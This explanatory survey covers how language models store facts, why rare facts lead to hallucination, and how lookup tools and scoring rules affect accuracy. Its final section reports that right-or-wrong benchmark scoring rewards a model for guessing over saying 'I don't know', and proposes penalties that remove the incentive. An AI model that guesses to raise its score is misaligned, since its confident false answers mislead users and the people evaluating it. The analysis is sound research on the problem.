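When facts have more than two possible answers, bits measure storage better than the VC dimension does. Storing one of 365 equally likely dates takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so a million birthdays take 8.5 million bits. This total is the logarithm of the number of possible birthday tables, which overstated the number of examples a learner needs but correctly measures storage, because each table needs its own setting of the parameters. A network with 16-bit parameters needs at least 532,000 of them to store the birthdays.

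A network can store the same facts with fewer parameters if each parameter carries more bits, so *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) counts both. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), that paper's main result is that a transformer can memorize N facts with on the order of √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. If exactly a thousand parameters stored a million yes/no facts, each parameter would have to carry at least a thousand bits.

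### Measured capacities

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much trained networks store in practice. They invented up to 10 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, which together take 47.6 bits to specify. They trained models with one million to 500 million parameters on short biographies of these people, then calculated how many bits each model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct values. For example, a model that gives the correct birth date a probability of one half has stored 15 of the date's 16 bits.

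When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The same model could store 1.6 billion birthdays if it stored nothing else and did not have to learn the names.

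When each fact appeared only 100 times in training (100 "exposures"), the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. The theorems on missing mass treat a fact as known after a single mention, but a network changes its parameters only slightly at each training step and needs many mentions. The wording of those mentions also matters. When every mention of a person repeated the same biography, models could complete the biography but could almost never answer questions about the person.

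The rest of the training text also affects what a model stores. In one experiment, seven eighths of the text described 100 million other invented people, each mentioned less than once on average. The models then stored about a twentieth as much about the people in the remaining, useful eighth, even though they saw each of those facts 100 times. Showing them each fact 1,000 times nearly made up for the loss. When the seven eighths instead described the same thousand people repeatedly, there was no loss. A large number of very rare facts can therefore interfere with learning facts that are only moderately rare. Beginning each useful text with a special marker, much like a website's name, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of two.

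Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no patterns. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, for a total of 704 bits. They measured how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the sequences. Models with enough capacity memorized small data sets completely. As the data sets grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so trained networks make little use of the extra digits that the lookup construction depends on.

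Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, which has patterns. They found that predictions on new text got worse as the size of the data set approached the model's capacity, and improved once the data set exceeded it. They suggest this may be because a model that can't store each example separately has to store what the examples have in common. Arbitrary facts have nothing in common that would let a model save space this way.

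Newer measurements vary widely. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies adapters, small sets of parameters that developers add to a finished model and train separately. It reports up to 2 bits per adapter parameter, and perhaps more with longer training. Estimates for real collections of facts depend just as much on training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and others that memorizing Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 passes over the data. Basareh and colleagues point out that accuracy in that study kept improving up to 1,000 passes.

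Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and tuned the training settings for each data set. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize N random facts, where the width is the number of values the network uses to represent each token. From 45 facts to 49,920, this width grew only with the logarithm of N. But the network also stores a separate list of numbers for each entity, in a table that grew with the number of facts. The remaining parameters, whose number grows as (log N)², cannot hold N random facts at fixed precision once N is large, so the table must hold much of the information. The result therefore need not contradict the finding that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. It is useful for designing networks, but it does not reduce the number of bits needed to store each fact.

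In their other experiment, the capacity of trained networks grew more slowly than depth. The VC bounds would allow much faster growth, roughly with the square of the depth, because at a fixed width the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of layers.

### Facts a model has seen but not stored

A model that has seen more facts than it can store must get some of them wrong. Suppose it has B bits for M facts, each with K equally likely answers. Wang and colleagues show that the share D of these facts that it gets wrong must satisfy

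log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) ≤ B/M,

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). For birthdays, a D of zero requires the full 8.5 bits each. With half as many bits, at least 38.7% of the answers are wrong. This is better than storing half of the dates exactly and guessing the rest, which gives an error of 49.9%. The best method compares all the tables that the memory can represent and stores the one that agrees with the most facts. Errors on unseen facts come on top of this. Even so, additional facts need not make a model worse, because it could ignore those for which it has no room.

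### Accepting falsehoods to save memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, by Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li, examines how a model with limited memory judges false statements. It assumes a very long list of plausible statements, of which a small, random subset is true. The model has seen every true statement in training, and every other statement on the list counts as false.

In the simplest case, the model must accept every true statement. Suppose there are m of them and the model has b bits for each, so that its memory has 2^(bm) possible states. In each state it accepts some share q of the whole list. A random set of m statements lies entirely within the accepted ones with probability about qᵐ. The states must together cover every possible set of true statements, so 2^(bm) · qᵐ must be at least 1, which gives

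q ≥ 2^(−b).

With 5 bits per fact, the model accepts at least one false statement in 32.

For birthdays, 8.5 bits each are enough to answer every question about the people whose birthdays the model has stored. Suppose the model should also reject every date for a much larger group of people, whose birthdays it has not stored. With 8.5 bits per stored birthday, it accepts at least one in 365 of the false pairs of a person and a date, or about one date per person in this group. If the accepted pairs are spread at random, 63% of the group have at least one accepted date. Reducing this share to 1% takes about 15.2 bits per stored birthday, nearly twice as many. As the group grows without limit, no fixed number of bits per stored fact is enough to eliminate the errors.

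The full theorem also covers models that give each statement a confidence score. The minimum number of bits per fact is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the score distributions of true and false statements, which is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Guo and Li work out the best scores under a logarithmic penalty like the cross-entropy loss. All true statements get the same high score. Most false ones get zero, but a share 2^(−b) of them get the same high score as the true ones, so no threshold on the score can separate them from the facts.

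With 5 bits per fact and a test in which half of the statements are true, the best high score is 32/33, or 97%. This score is calibrated for that test, because on average 32 of every 33 statements the model accepts are true. But if there are a thousand false statements for every true one, about 97% of the statements the model accepts are false.

The logarithmic penalty is infinite if a model gives a true statement a score of zero, so the model can't reject any facts outright. A model that only has to accept or reject statements could forget some facts. With 5 bits per fact, rejecting half of the true statements reduces the share of false statements it accepts from one in 32 to about one in 4,096. Limited memory therefore forces a trade-off between forgetting facts and accepting falsehoods, and the best balance depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

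Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some false strings received scores as high as the true ones. The scores contained about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses. The excess was 14% to 22% when they fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion parameters to recognize 10,000 real book numbers or random ID numbers.

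Unlike in the explanation based on missing data, Guo and Li's model has seen all the facts, so more memory would help it but more text would not. Their theorem also shows that answering "I don't know" about everyone unseen takes memory, because the model must remember whom it has seen.

A model with 14 billion bits could easily store a million birthdays at 15 bits each. Guo and Li reply that only a small part of a model's capacity goes to such facts, because learning grammar and other common patterns reduces the training loss more. They cite an experiment by Pan and others with 400,000 synthetic profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times, and a model with 7.2 million made up nearly all its answers about them. But at 2 bits per parameter, the larger model had room for over a thousand bits per profile, so its errors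 probably came more from the small number of exposures than from a lack of space.

### Why single examples are worth memorizing

Developers often try to limit memorization because a model can memorize the mistakes in its training data. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that limiting memorization can lower accuracy when the data contain many rare groups. As Xu and colleagues summarize the result, near-optimal accuracy on such data can require memorizing labels that the learner has rarely seen.

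Suppose a collection of a million bird photographs includes only one picture of a certain species, whose name can't be inferred from other birds. The label might be a mistake, or the species might make up about one in a million of all bird pictures. A learner that ignores the label makes very few extra errors on this species, but it does the same for every species it has seen once, and these errors add up. In the earlier corpus of 20 sentences about birthdays, four people appear once, and each accounts for 1% of the source. A learner that remembers them has no answer for 25% of new questions, compared with 29% if it ignores single mentions.

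Xu and colleagues connect this argument to the singleton rate, because the facts it counts are the ones a learner must memorize from a single example. In 2021, Brown and others constructed learning problems that require even more memorization. To reach high accuracy on them, a learner must store a large amount of information about the training data, including details that are irrelevant to the task. Feldman and others showed in 2026 that removing some of the training data can help a model with limited capacity use that capacity better.

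## Experiments on rare facts in language models

To test whether a model recalls common facts better than rare ones, researchers need to know how often its training text states each fact. The developers of leading models do not publish their training text, so most studies use smaller models whose training data is public.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study. It used an entity linker, a program that works out which person, place or thing a phrase refers to. For each question, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. If the question is where Einstein was born, these are the documents that mention both Einstein and Ulm. Accuracy rose with the count for several question sets, training collections and models of up to 176 billion parameters,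 and the researchers report causal evidence as well as a correlation. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions that few documents support.

A document can mention Einstein and Ulm without saying that he was born there. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) therefore counts only documents that answer a given question. It studies nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 97 million public web documents. For each of 14,180 questions from two standard sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, a search engine retrieves the 100 best-matching documents. A program keeps those that contain the answer, and a language model then reads the surrounding text and rejects documents where the answer appears only by coincidence. One question asks whom Justin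 Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about. The expected answer is Rihanna, but a page about Icelandic musicians who have worked with Rihanna does not count. About two thirds of the Natural Questions questions and 71% of the SQuAD questions had at least one supporting document.

In the models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with one to five. On Natural Questions, a 1.9-billion-parameter model gave the exact answer to 0.8% of questions with no supporting document and 19.6% of questions with at least one. On SQuAD the figures were 1.5% and 11.4%. The missing-mass argument predicts such a drop for facts the model has never seen. But some unsupported questions, such as one that asks who won "last year's" women's college basketball, are hard for other reasons.

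The smallest model, with 561 million parameters, showed no effect of frequency. Gu and colleagues suggest that it lacked the capacity to memorize. However, it answered only about 2% of questions correctly even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so it may instead have been bad at answering questions.

### One person, several names

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model learns a fact about a person or only about a name. The footballer Pelé, for example, also appears in texts as Edson Arantes do Nascimento. The paper mainly reports on Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 300 billion tokens. An entity linker counted how often the Pile mentions each entity, and how often under each name. The questions covered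 16 kinds of fact, such as occupation and place of birth, and 2,112 facts had usable counts.

For the largest Pythia model, accuracy correlated at 0.22 with the logarithm of the entity's total count and at 0.18 with the logarithm of the count for the name used in the question. Both correlations are statistically reliable but weak. An entity's frequency accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between questions (0.22² ≈ 0.05). One likely reason is that the linker counts mentions of a person rather than statements of the fact. For example, a newspaper may name a footballer thousands of times without giving his birthplace.

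The two counts tend to rise together, so Nishida and colleagues also calculated each count's correlation with accuracy while holding the other constant. The correlation was 0.14 for the entity count and 0.07 for the name count. When the question used the entity's usual name, the correlations were 0.15 and about zero. Mentions under other names therefore seem to help a model answer questions that use the usual name.

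The transfer is far from complete. In a preliminary test, the same model answered 14,489 pairs of questions that differed only in the name. Of the questions it got right under the usual name, it got about 40% wrong under the alternative. For example, it identified David Guetta as a DJ but called Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, an actor. In the main tests, which covered 13 models, differences in spelling or punctuation mattered much less than entirely different names.

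### What the counts cannot separate

A fact that appears in 60 documents usually appears in many different wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented people showed that varied wording helps on its own, so we can't tell from a count of documents how much of the benefit comes from more mentions and how much from more wordings.

Accuracy also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can often reduce its training loss on a rare fact by predicting a common answer, for instance that somebody born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. Suppose a model remembers 50% of common facts and 10% of rare ones, and guesses the rest. For birthdays, which are hard to guess, its accuracy will be close to 50% and 10%. For occupations, if the best guess is right 40% of the time, its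 accuracy will be 70% and 46%. The model remembers the same share of facts in both cases, but its accuracy on common facts is about five times its accuracy on rare ones for birthdays, and only 1.5 times for occupations. A study can therefore overstate or understate the effect of frequency if it uses different kinds of question for famous and obscure people.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reduces this problem by choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess. Some ask for the exact year in which an institution was founded, which leaves about 500 plausible answers. Others ask for a computer scientist's research area, which is easier to guess, so the model must also name a real paper, system, employer or co-author.

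### Controlling the singleton rate

A more direct way to test the theory is to make the training data. Miao and Kearns did this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025, revised 2026) to test Kalai and Vempala's theorem that the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration and some smaller terms.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, taken from the film database IMDb. They copied each statement a random number of times, drawn from a power law, and then sampled 10,000 training statements from the result. They varied the singleton rate from about 0% to about 100% by changing the power law's exponent. They then had each trained model generate 10,000 statements and counted every false combination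 as a hallucination.

As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is only half the singleton rate, which is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration rose too. At a singleton rate of 100%, with 10,000 examples and a δ of 1%, the sampling-error term is about 6 percentage points. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the theorem's other conditions hold, a hallucination rate of 50% requires a miscalibration of at least 44%. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to the direction of the effects, since the sizes varied a lot between kinds of model. They did not check the inequality itself.

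Changing the singleton rate also changed the number of different facts. A set of 10,000 statements contains at most 5,000 different facts if none are singletons, and 10,000 if all are. A bigram model predicts each item from only the one before it, so it can begin a statement with the cast of one film and end it with the director of another. More films create more chances for this mixing, so some of the increase in hallucination may come from it rather than from missing facts.

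Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four transformers on invented biographies that included a birth date, home town and employer. Two were versions of T5, which processes its input with one network and generates its output with another, and two were versions of GPT-2, which uses a single network for both. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and hallucinated less when the rate was lower.

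The researchers repeated some training examples to change miscalibration without changing the original sample's singleton rate. The copies contain no new facts, but they make the model overconfident about the repeated examples. In the bigram models, adding one extra copy of each of 312 statements, about 6% of the training data, halved hallucination in some cases. Copying every statement had no effect, because doubling all the counts does not change the probabilities.

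The transformers gave mixed results. For the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Most current chatbots resemble GPT-2 in design more than T5, so the smaller reduction is probably the better estimate for them. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the four models.

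These experiments measured the hallucination rate in biographies that the models wrote without being asked about anyone in particular. A model can lower this rate without learning anything new by writing more often about people whose details it already reproduces accurately. Miao and Kearns also tested direct questions, such as a named person's birthday. After the repetition began, the T5 model's hallucination rate fell, but its accuracy on these questions improved only slightly and then levelled off, while ordinary training kept improving it slowly. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained with repetition may also bring up the repeated facts too often. They chose the examples to repeat at random and suspect that repeating singletons would work better, but they have not tried it.

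### New statements that are true

Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves a model almost no chance of saying anything both new and true. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry, where known compounds make some unseen formulas far more plausible than others.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* therefore adds a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each of which is true with a probability between α and β given the training data. The old assumption still applies to all other unseen statements. The expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among a model's statements from the frontier is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). This ratio is one to one if every candidate has an even chance of being true, and one to nine if the chance is one in ten. For guesses at unseen birthdays,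 it is one to 364.

Discoveries and hallucinations both come from the probability that a model gives to unseen statements. For a calibrated model this is about equal to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the expected probability of a discovery is at most

β · (sr + miscalibration + √(3 ln(3/δ)/n)),

where sr is the singleton rate, as before. A high singleton rate thus leaves more room for discoveries as well as for errors.

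The researchers tested this prediction on two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In the first task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and the positions of the atoms in a crystal, but not which element was at each position, and had to propose the exact formula. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in a copy from September 2025, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. A singleton was a set of elements that occurred only once in the training data. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, contain the same set of elements. The models trained first on 10,000 examples and then on 4,000 more with written reasoning.

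When none of the training examples were singletons, gpt-oss-20b found the correct formula within 16 attempts for 21.3% of the test materials. This rose only to 22.5% when half were singletons, but to 27.8% when all were. The second task was to find a single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would alter its regulatory activity in three types of cell in a specified way. A sequence counted as a singleton if it overlapped with no other by more than 150 letters. In both tasks, both models made more discoveries as the share of singletons rose.

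Training data with more singletons also cover more kinds of material, which could itself explain the increase in discoveries. To separate the two effects, the researchers built training sets of 10,000 examples that always covered exactly 5,000 sets of elements, and varied the share of singletons from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still increased with the share of singletons. This control for variety, which the film experiment lacks, was tested on only one model and part of the range. A singleton in this study is also a group of related materials with a single example, whereas in the theorems it is a fact stated once. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of spreading examples thinly over many parts of chemistry, which is not quite what the theorems describe.

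The results show that the assumption of equal likelihood fails for materials. If all unseen formulas were equally likely to be true, the model would almost never find the right one. The information in the question also matters, since giving the model only the elements halved its success rate from 27.8% to 13.9%.

The model still could not completely separate truths from falsehoods. On unseen materials from the same 2024 copy of the database, both discoveries and hallucinations increased with the share of singletons. On the later materials, 98% to 99% of the model's proposals were new regardless of the training set, so more discoveries meant fewer hallucinations.

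When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage data three or five times instead of once, singletons no longer increased discoveries. The extra passes helped when there were few singletons but hurt when there were many. Repetition made models less likely to generate new false statements in Miao and Kearns's experiments, and it may also make them less likely to generate new true ones.

### Have larger models closed the gap?

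Larger models have narrowed the gap between common and rare facts but have not closed it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li describes years of asking new models about Hackergame, a hacking contest run by students at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed 19 challenges from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from several years.

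Li's benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Among models of the same size, newer ones improved by an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li calculates that the gain would have been 1.29 points a month if factual recall had improved as fast as reasoning ability. At the most obscure level, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably give both the research area and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

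*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite, that leading models have stored nearly everything. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. A fact counted as known only if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might have to say where Oasis played their first gig, and also which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. When they didn't write out their reasoning, the same two models failed this test for 25% to 33% of the facts.

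In leading models, the gap between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points for storage but often more than 25 points for recall. Part of this contrast comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A test that models nearly always pass also leaves little room for a gap. But the recall gap is still large, and when models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Models therefore miss some rare facts that they have learned.

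The two studies are compatible because "rare" means something different in each. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia, which nearly all developers are likely to include in their training data, and other websites often repeat its content. A computer scientist with 10 citations may not appear in Wikipedia.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for rarer facts in web documents that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. They chose 1,094 questions to which sources give conflicting answers. For instance, some say that Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910 and others say 27 August. The model has to give both answers.

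| Model | No accepted answer, or a wrong one | One answer only | Both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 81.4% | 17.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 41.5% | 46.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 8.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7% | 47.2% | 50.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 45.3% | 52.4% |

The best models now rarely fail completely, but even Kimi K3, the highest scorer of the 32 tested, gave both answers only about half the time. Pan and colleagues counted the documents in their own web collection that supported each answer. Models were more likely to give both answers when the less common one had more support. Support for the more common answer mainly predicted whether they could answer at all.

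These facts are less rare than their source suggests, because Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative websites, such as Wikipedia, confirmed both answers. A model may also have learned both dates but give only the one to which it assigns a higher probability. None of the three studies can show how well leading models recall a fact that appears exactly once in their training text, because only the models' developers could identify such facts.

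## Asking, looking up and declining to answer

The bounds on learning arbitrary facts assume a learner that doesn't choose its examples, answers from memory and responds to every question. They no longer apply in the same form if the learner can choose what to ask, consult a source or decline to answer.

### Choosing the questions

The papaya buyer needed 90 labelled papayas for an error of at most 5% with 99% probability. Suppose the buyer can easily measure softness but wants to taste as few papayas as possible. The buyer can then line up 90 papayas by softness and taste the middle one. If it is tasty, so are all the softer ones, and if it is not, neither are the harder ones. Either way, only the other half still needs labels, and the buyer can taste the middle papaya of that half next. A threshold can label the 90 papayas in 91 ways, and each tasting roughly halves the number of ways left,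 so seven tastings are enough. The buyer ends up with the same 90 labels and so has the same guarantee.

For an error of 0.1%, the buyer needs 4,603 papayas but has to taste only 13 of them. The number of labels grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. The unlabelled papayas are still necessary, because they show how softness is distributed across the market's fruit. Without looking at the market, the buyer could choose seven softnesses to taste and locate the threshold to within 1/128 of the scale, but most of the fruit might fall in that range.

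This works because one papaya's label determines the labels of many others, whereas with arbitrary yes/no facts, each answer tells the learner only one fact. If a million facts are equally common, a learner must know 98% of them to reach an average error of 1%, which takes 980,000 questions. Random examples would take 3.9 million, and choosing the questions reduces that number only by avoiding repeats.

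Choosing which questions to ask helps more when the facts are rare. Under the worst distribution for random examples, a learner needed 18.4 million examples to reach an average error of 1%, and nearly all of them repeated one common fact. A learner that knows which questions are rare can reach the same error by asking about 632,000 of them, and can eliminate every error by asking a million. Choosing the questions removes the factor 1/ε, which comes from waiting for rare facts to appear, but the number of questions still grows in proportion to the number of facts.

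Asking cleverer questions hardly reduces the number a learner needs. A learner could ask whether an odd number of people on some list were born in the first half of the year, but the reply is still yes or no, so on average it can at best halve the number of possible tables of answers. A million yes-or-no facts have 2^1,000,000 possible tables, so learning all the facts takes a million questions. If 1% of the learner's final answers may be wrong, the minimum falls only to about 919,000.

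The number of questions needed to learn a birthday also depends on their form. A learner that can ask "When is Ada's birthday?" needs one. Valiant's oracle only labels single inputs, such as "Is 3 July Ada's birthday?", and going through the dates one by one takes 183 questions on average.

### Queries in Valiant's original model

Hanneke and colleagues prove that queries cannot remove the dependence on the VC dimension in Valiant's model, where the learner sees only positive examples and must never label a negative case positive. If a total of m examples and queries is enough to identify two thirds of the positive cases with probability two thirds, the dimension is at most 9m + 1. A family of dimension one million therefore needs at least 111,111 examples and queries, even for this modest goal.

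A small dimension does not guarantee success in this model either. Suppose there are infinitely many varieties of papaya, and either all of them are safe to eat or all but one are. This family has dimension 1, because no function in it labels two varieties unsafe. A PAC learner can call every variety safe unless it sees the unsafe one, which it probably will if that variety is common. If that variety is rare, the learner will rarely be wrong. But Valiant's learner can't call a variety safe unless it has seen it or asked about it, because it might be the unsafe one. If the market's fruit is spread over enough varieties, any fixed number of examples and queries covers almost none of it.

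Hanneke and colleagues give an exact condition for learnability on finite sets of inputs. For any set of positive examples, there must be a series of questions whose answers certify the set, meaning that they rule out every function that would label one of the examples no. The number of questions can grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the inputs. Two questions are enough for intervals, because if the hardest and softest papayas in the sample are tasty, so is every papaya between them. Confirming Ada's birthday gives no information about Ben's, so birthdays need at least one question per person.

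Queries can help a great deal when the family has structure, as with half-planes. No learner can learn half-planes from positive examples alone under Valiant's rule about errors, but Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that learns them from positive examples and queries. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε, while the number of queries grows only as a power of log(1/ε). The papaya buyer similarly measures many papayas but tastes only a few.

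A language model's developers, not the model itself, choose its pretraining text. Adding a directory that lists a million birthdays once each is a way of asking a million chosen questions. In practice, one listing of each birthday is not enough, because networks must be trained on a fact many times before they store it reliably.

### Looking the answer up

A learner that consults a source doesn't have to store the answers. Its input is the question and access to the source, and it has to learn a rule for finding the answer there. The same rule works whether the question is about Einstein or a village teacher.

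Suppose a database has 20 fields, and a model must learn which field answers each of four kinds of question. There are 20⁴, or 160,000, possible rules, so their VC dimension is at most 17. The bound for finite families guarantees an error of at most 1% with 99% probability after 1,659 examples, whether the database lists a thousand people or a billion. By comparison, memorizing a million birthdays took about 36.7 million examples in the worst case.

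*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about parameters. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute such as birthplace, and a value. A model that answers from memory needs parameters in proportion to the number of facts, by the same bit-counting argument used for birthdays. In the paper's experiments, each invented person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. That comes to 31.2 bits per person, so a million people would fill 15.6 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

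Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer that can query a database and has at most eight blocks of layers. It recognizes the attribute from the wording of the question, writes the fixed opening of a database query for that attribute, and copies the name from the question into the query. When the database returns the value, the transformer copies it into the answer. The number of parameters grows no faster than the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on the number of people. The theorem establishes only that suitable parameters exist, not whether training would find them or how many examples that would take.

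Calculators similarly reduce how much a model must memorize. *T1* (2025) considers a model that checks whether equations of the form a + b = c are true. In its analysis, access to a tool cuts the information the model must memorize about its training data from the order of M³ to zero, where M sets the size of the table of sums. This comparison somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because a model that has learned to add doesn't need the table either. No similar rule would let a model work out people's birthdays without memorizing them or looking them up.

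### What the lookup experiments found

Houliston and colleagues trained small transformers of about 2,000 to 600,000 parameters from scratch and recorded the smallest that could recall at least 95% of the facts. Models that answered from memory needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. At an average of 7.8 bits per fact, this is just under one bit per parameter, or about half the best capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Smaller models were enough when members of the same family shared a birthplace, address and occupation more often, as one would expect if the models had fewer independent facts to store.

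For models with a database, the required size stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. Below that number, they still memorized the facts, and when given a database of new people, they did worse than a model that gave the same answer to every question. Above about 1,000 facts, they learned to write proper queries and could use databases they had never seen. Besides access to a source, a model therefore needs training data varied enough to make looking facts up easier to learn than memorizing them.

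The researchers then fine-tuned existing language models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on 500 to 50,000 invented facts. Models that memorized the facts became worse at an unrelated test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. Small models trained on many facts declined the most, but larger models also declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Models that learned to query a database kept nearly all their ability. They learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps when trained on enough facts, whereas memorizing took more steps as the number of facts grew. However, querying makes each answer slower, and training sometimes became unstable if it continued after the model had learned to use the tool.

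These results are clear, but the lookups were easy. Every question followed a fixed template, every name matched an entry, and the database was always right. With real sources, the model may search for Edson Arantes do Nascimento on a site that lists him only as Pelé, or find the birthday of somebody else with the same name. Two sources may also disagree, as they do about Mother Teresa's birthday. Houliston and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only structured databases.

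A source can also lack the fact. If nobody has published a person's birthday, searching will not find it, and people who are rare in training text are likely to be rare in other sources too. The missing mass is now the probability that a question concerns something absent from the source. It should be much smaller than the missing mass for the training text, since a fact needs to appear only once in a database, and the database can be updated after training.

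When the search finds the true date, the bound for base models no longer constrains the model, because it can recognize the date as true. When the search fails, the model still has to guess or decline. Kalai and colleagues point out that in that case search does not change the incentive to guess, which depends on how developers score the model's answers.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

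Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer that is right with probability p therefore earns p points on average, so answering never scores worse on average than declining. A model that guesses randomly on a thousand unseen birthdays earns about 2.7 points and makes about 997 false statements. Declining every question would avoid those false statements but earn nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that declining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answers.

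They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing a false statement. A developer who chooses between two models by their benchmark scores will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses. A separate test for hallucination can do little to offset this if all the other tests reward guessing.

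A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs c points and "I don't know" still earns zero. An answer that is right with probability p earns on average

p − c(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, we set c/(1 + c) equal to t and solve for c:

c = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 (0.75/0.25), and 9 when t is 0.9. The 2025 paper gives the formula correctly but prints 2 as the penalty for 0.75, which would put the threshold at two thirds. With a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. With a penalty of 2, the 70% answer would gain 0.1 on average, so a model would score higher by giving it than by declining.

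Any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes random guesses at birthdays lose points on average. Questions with few plausible answers need a larger penalty. Older versions of the American SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. This sets t at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guesses neither gained nor lost points on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions, and doing so in the main benchmarks as well as in special tests for hallucination. If the threshold is hidden, which model scores best depends on the penalty for wrong answers, since a high penalty favours models that often decline to answer and a low one favours models that rarely do. If the threshold is stated, the same model can be best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds it. Researchers can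 check this behaviour by varying the threshold and comparing how often the model answers and how often it is wrong.

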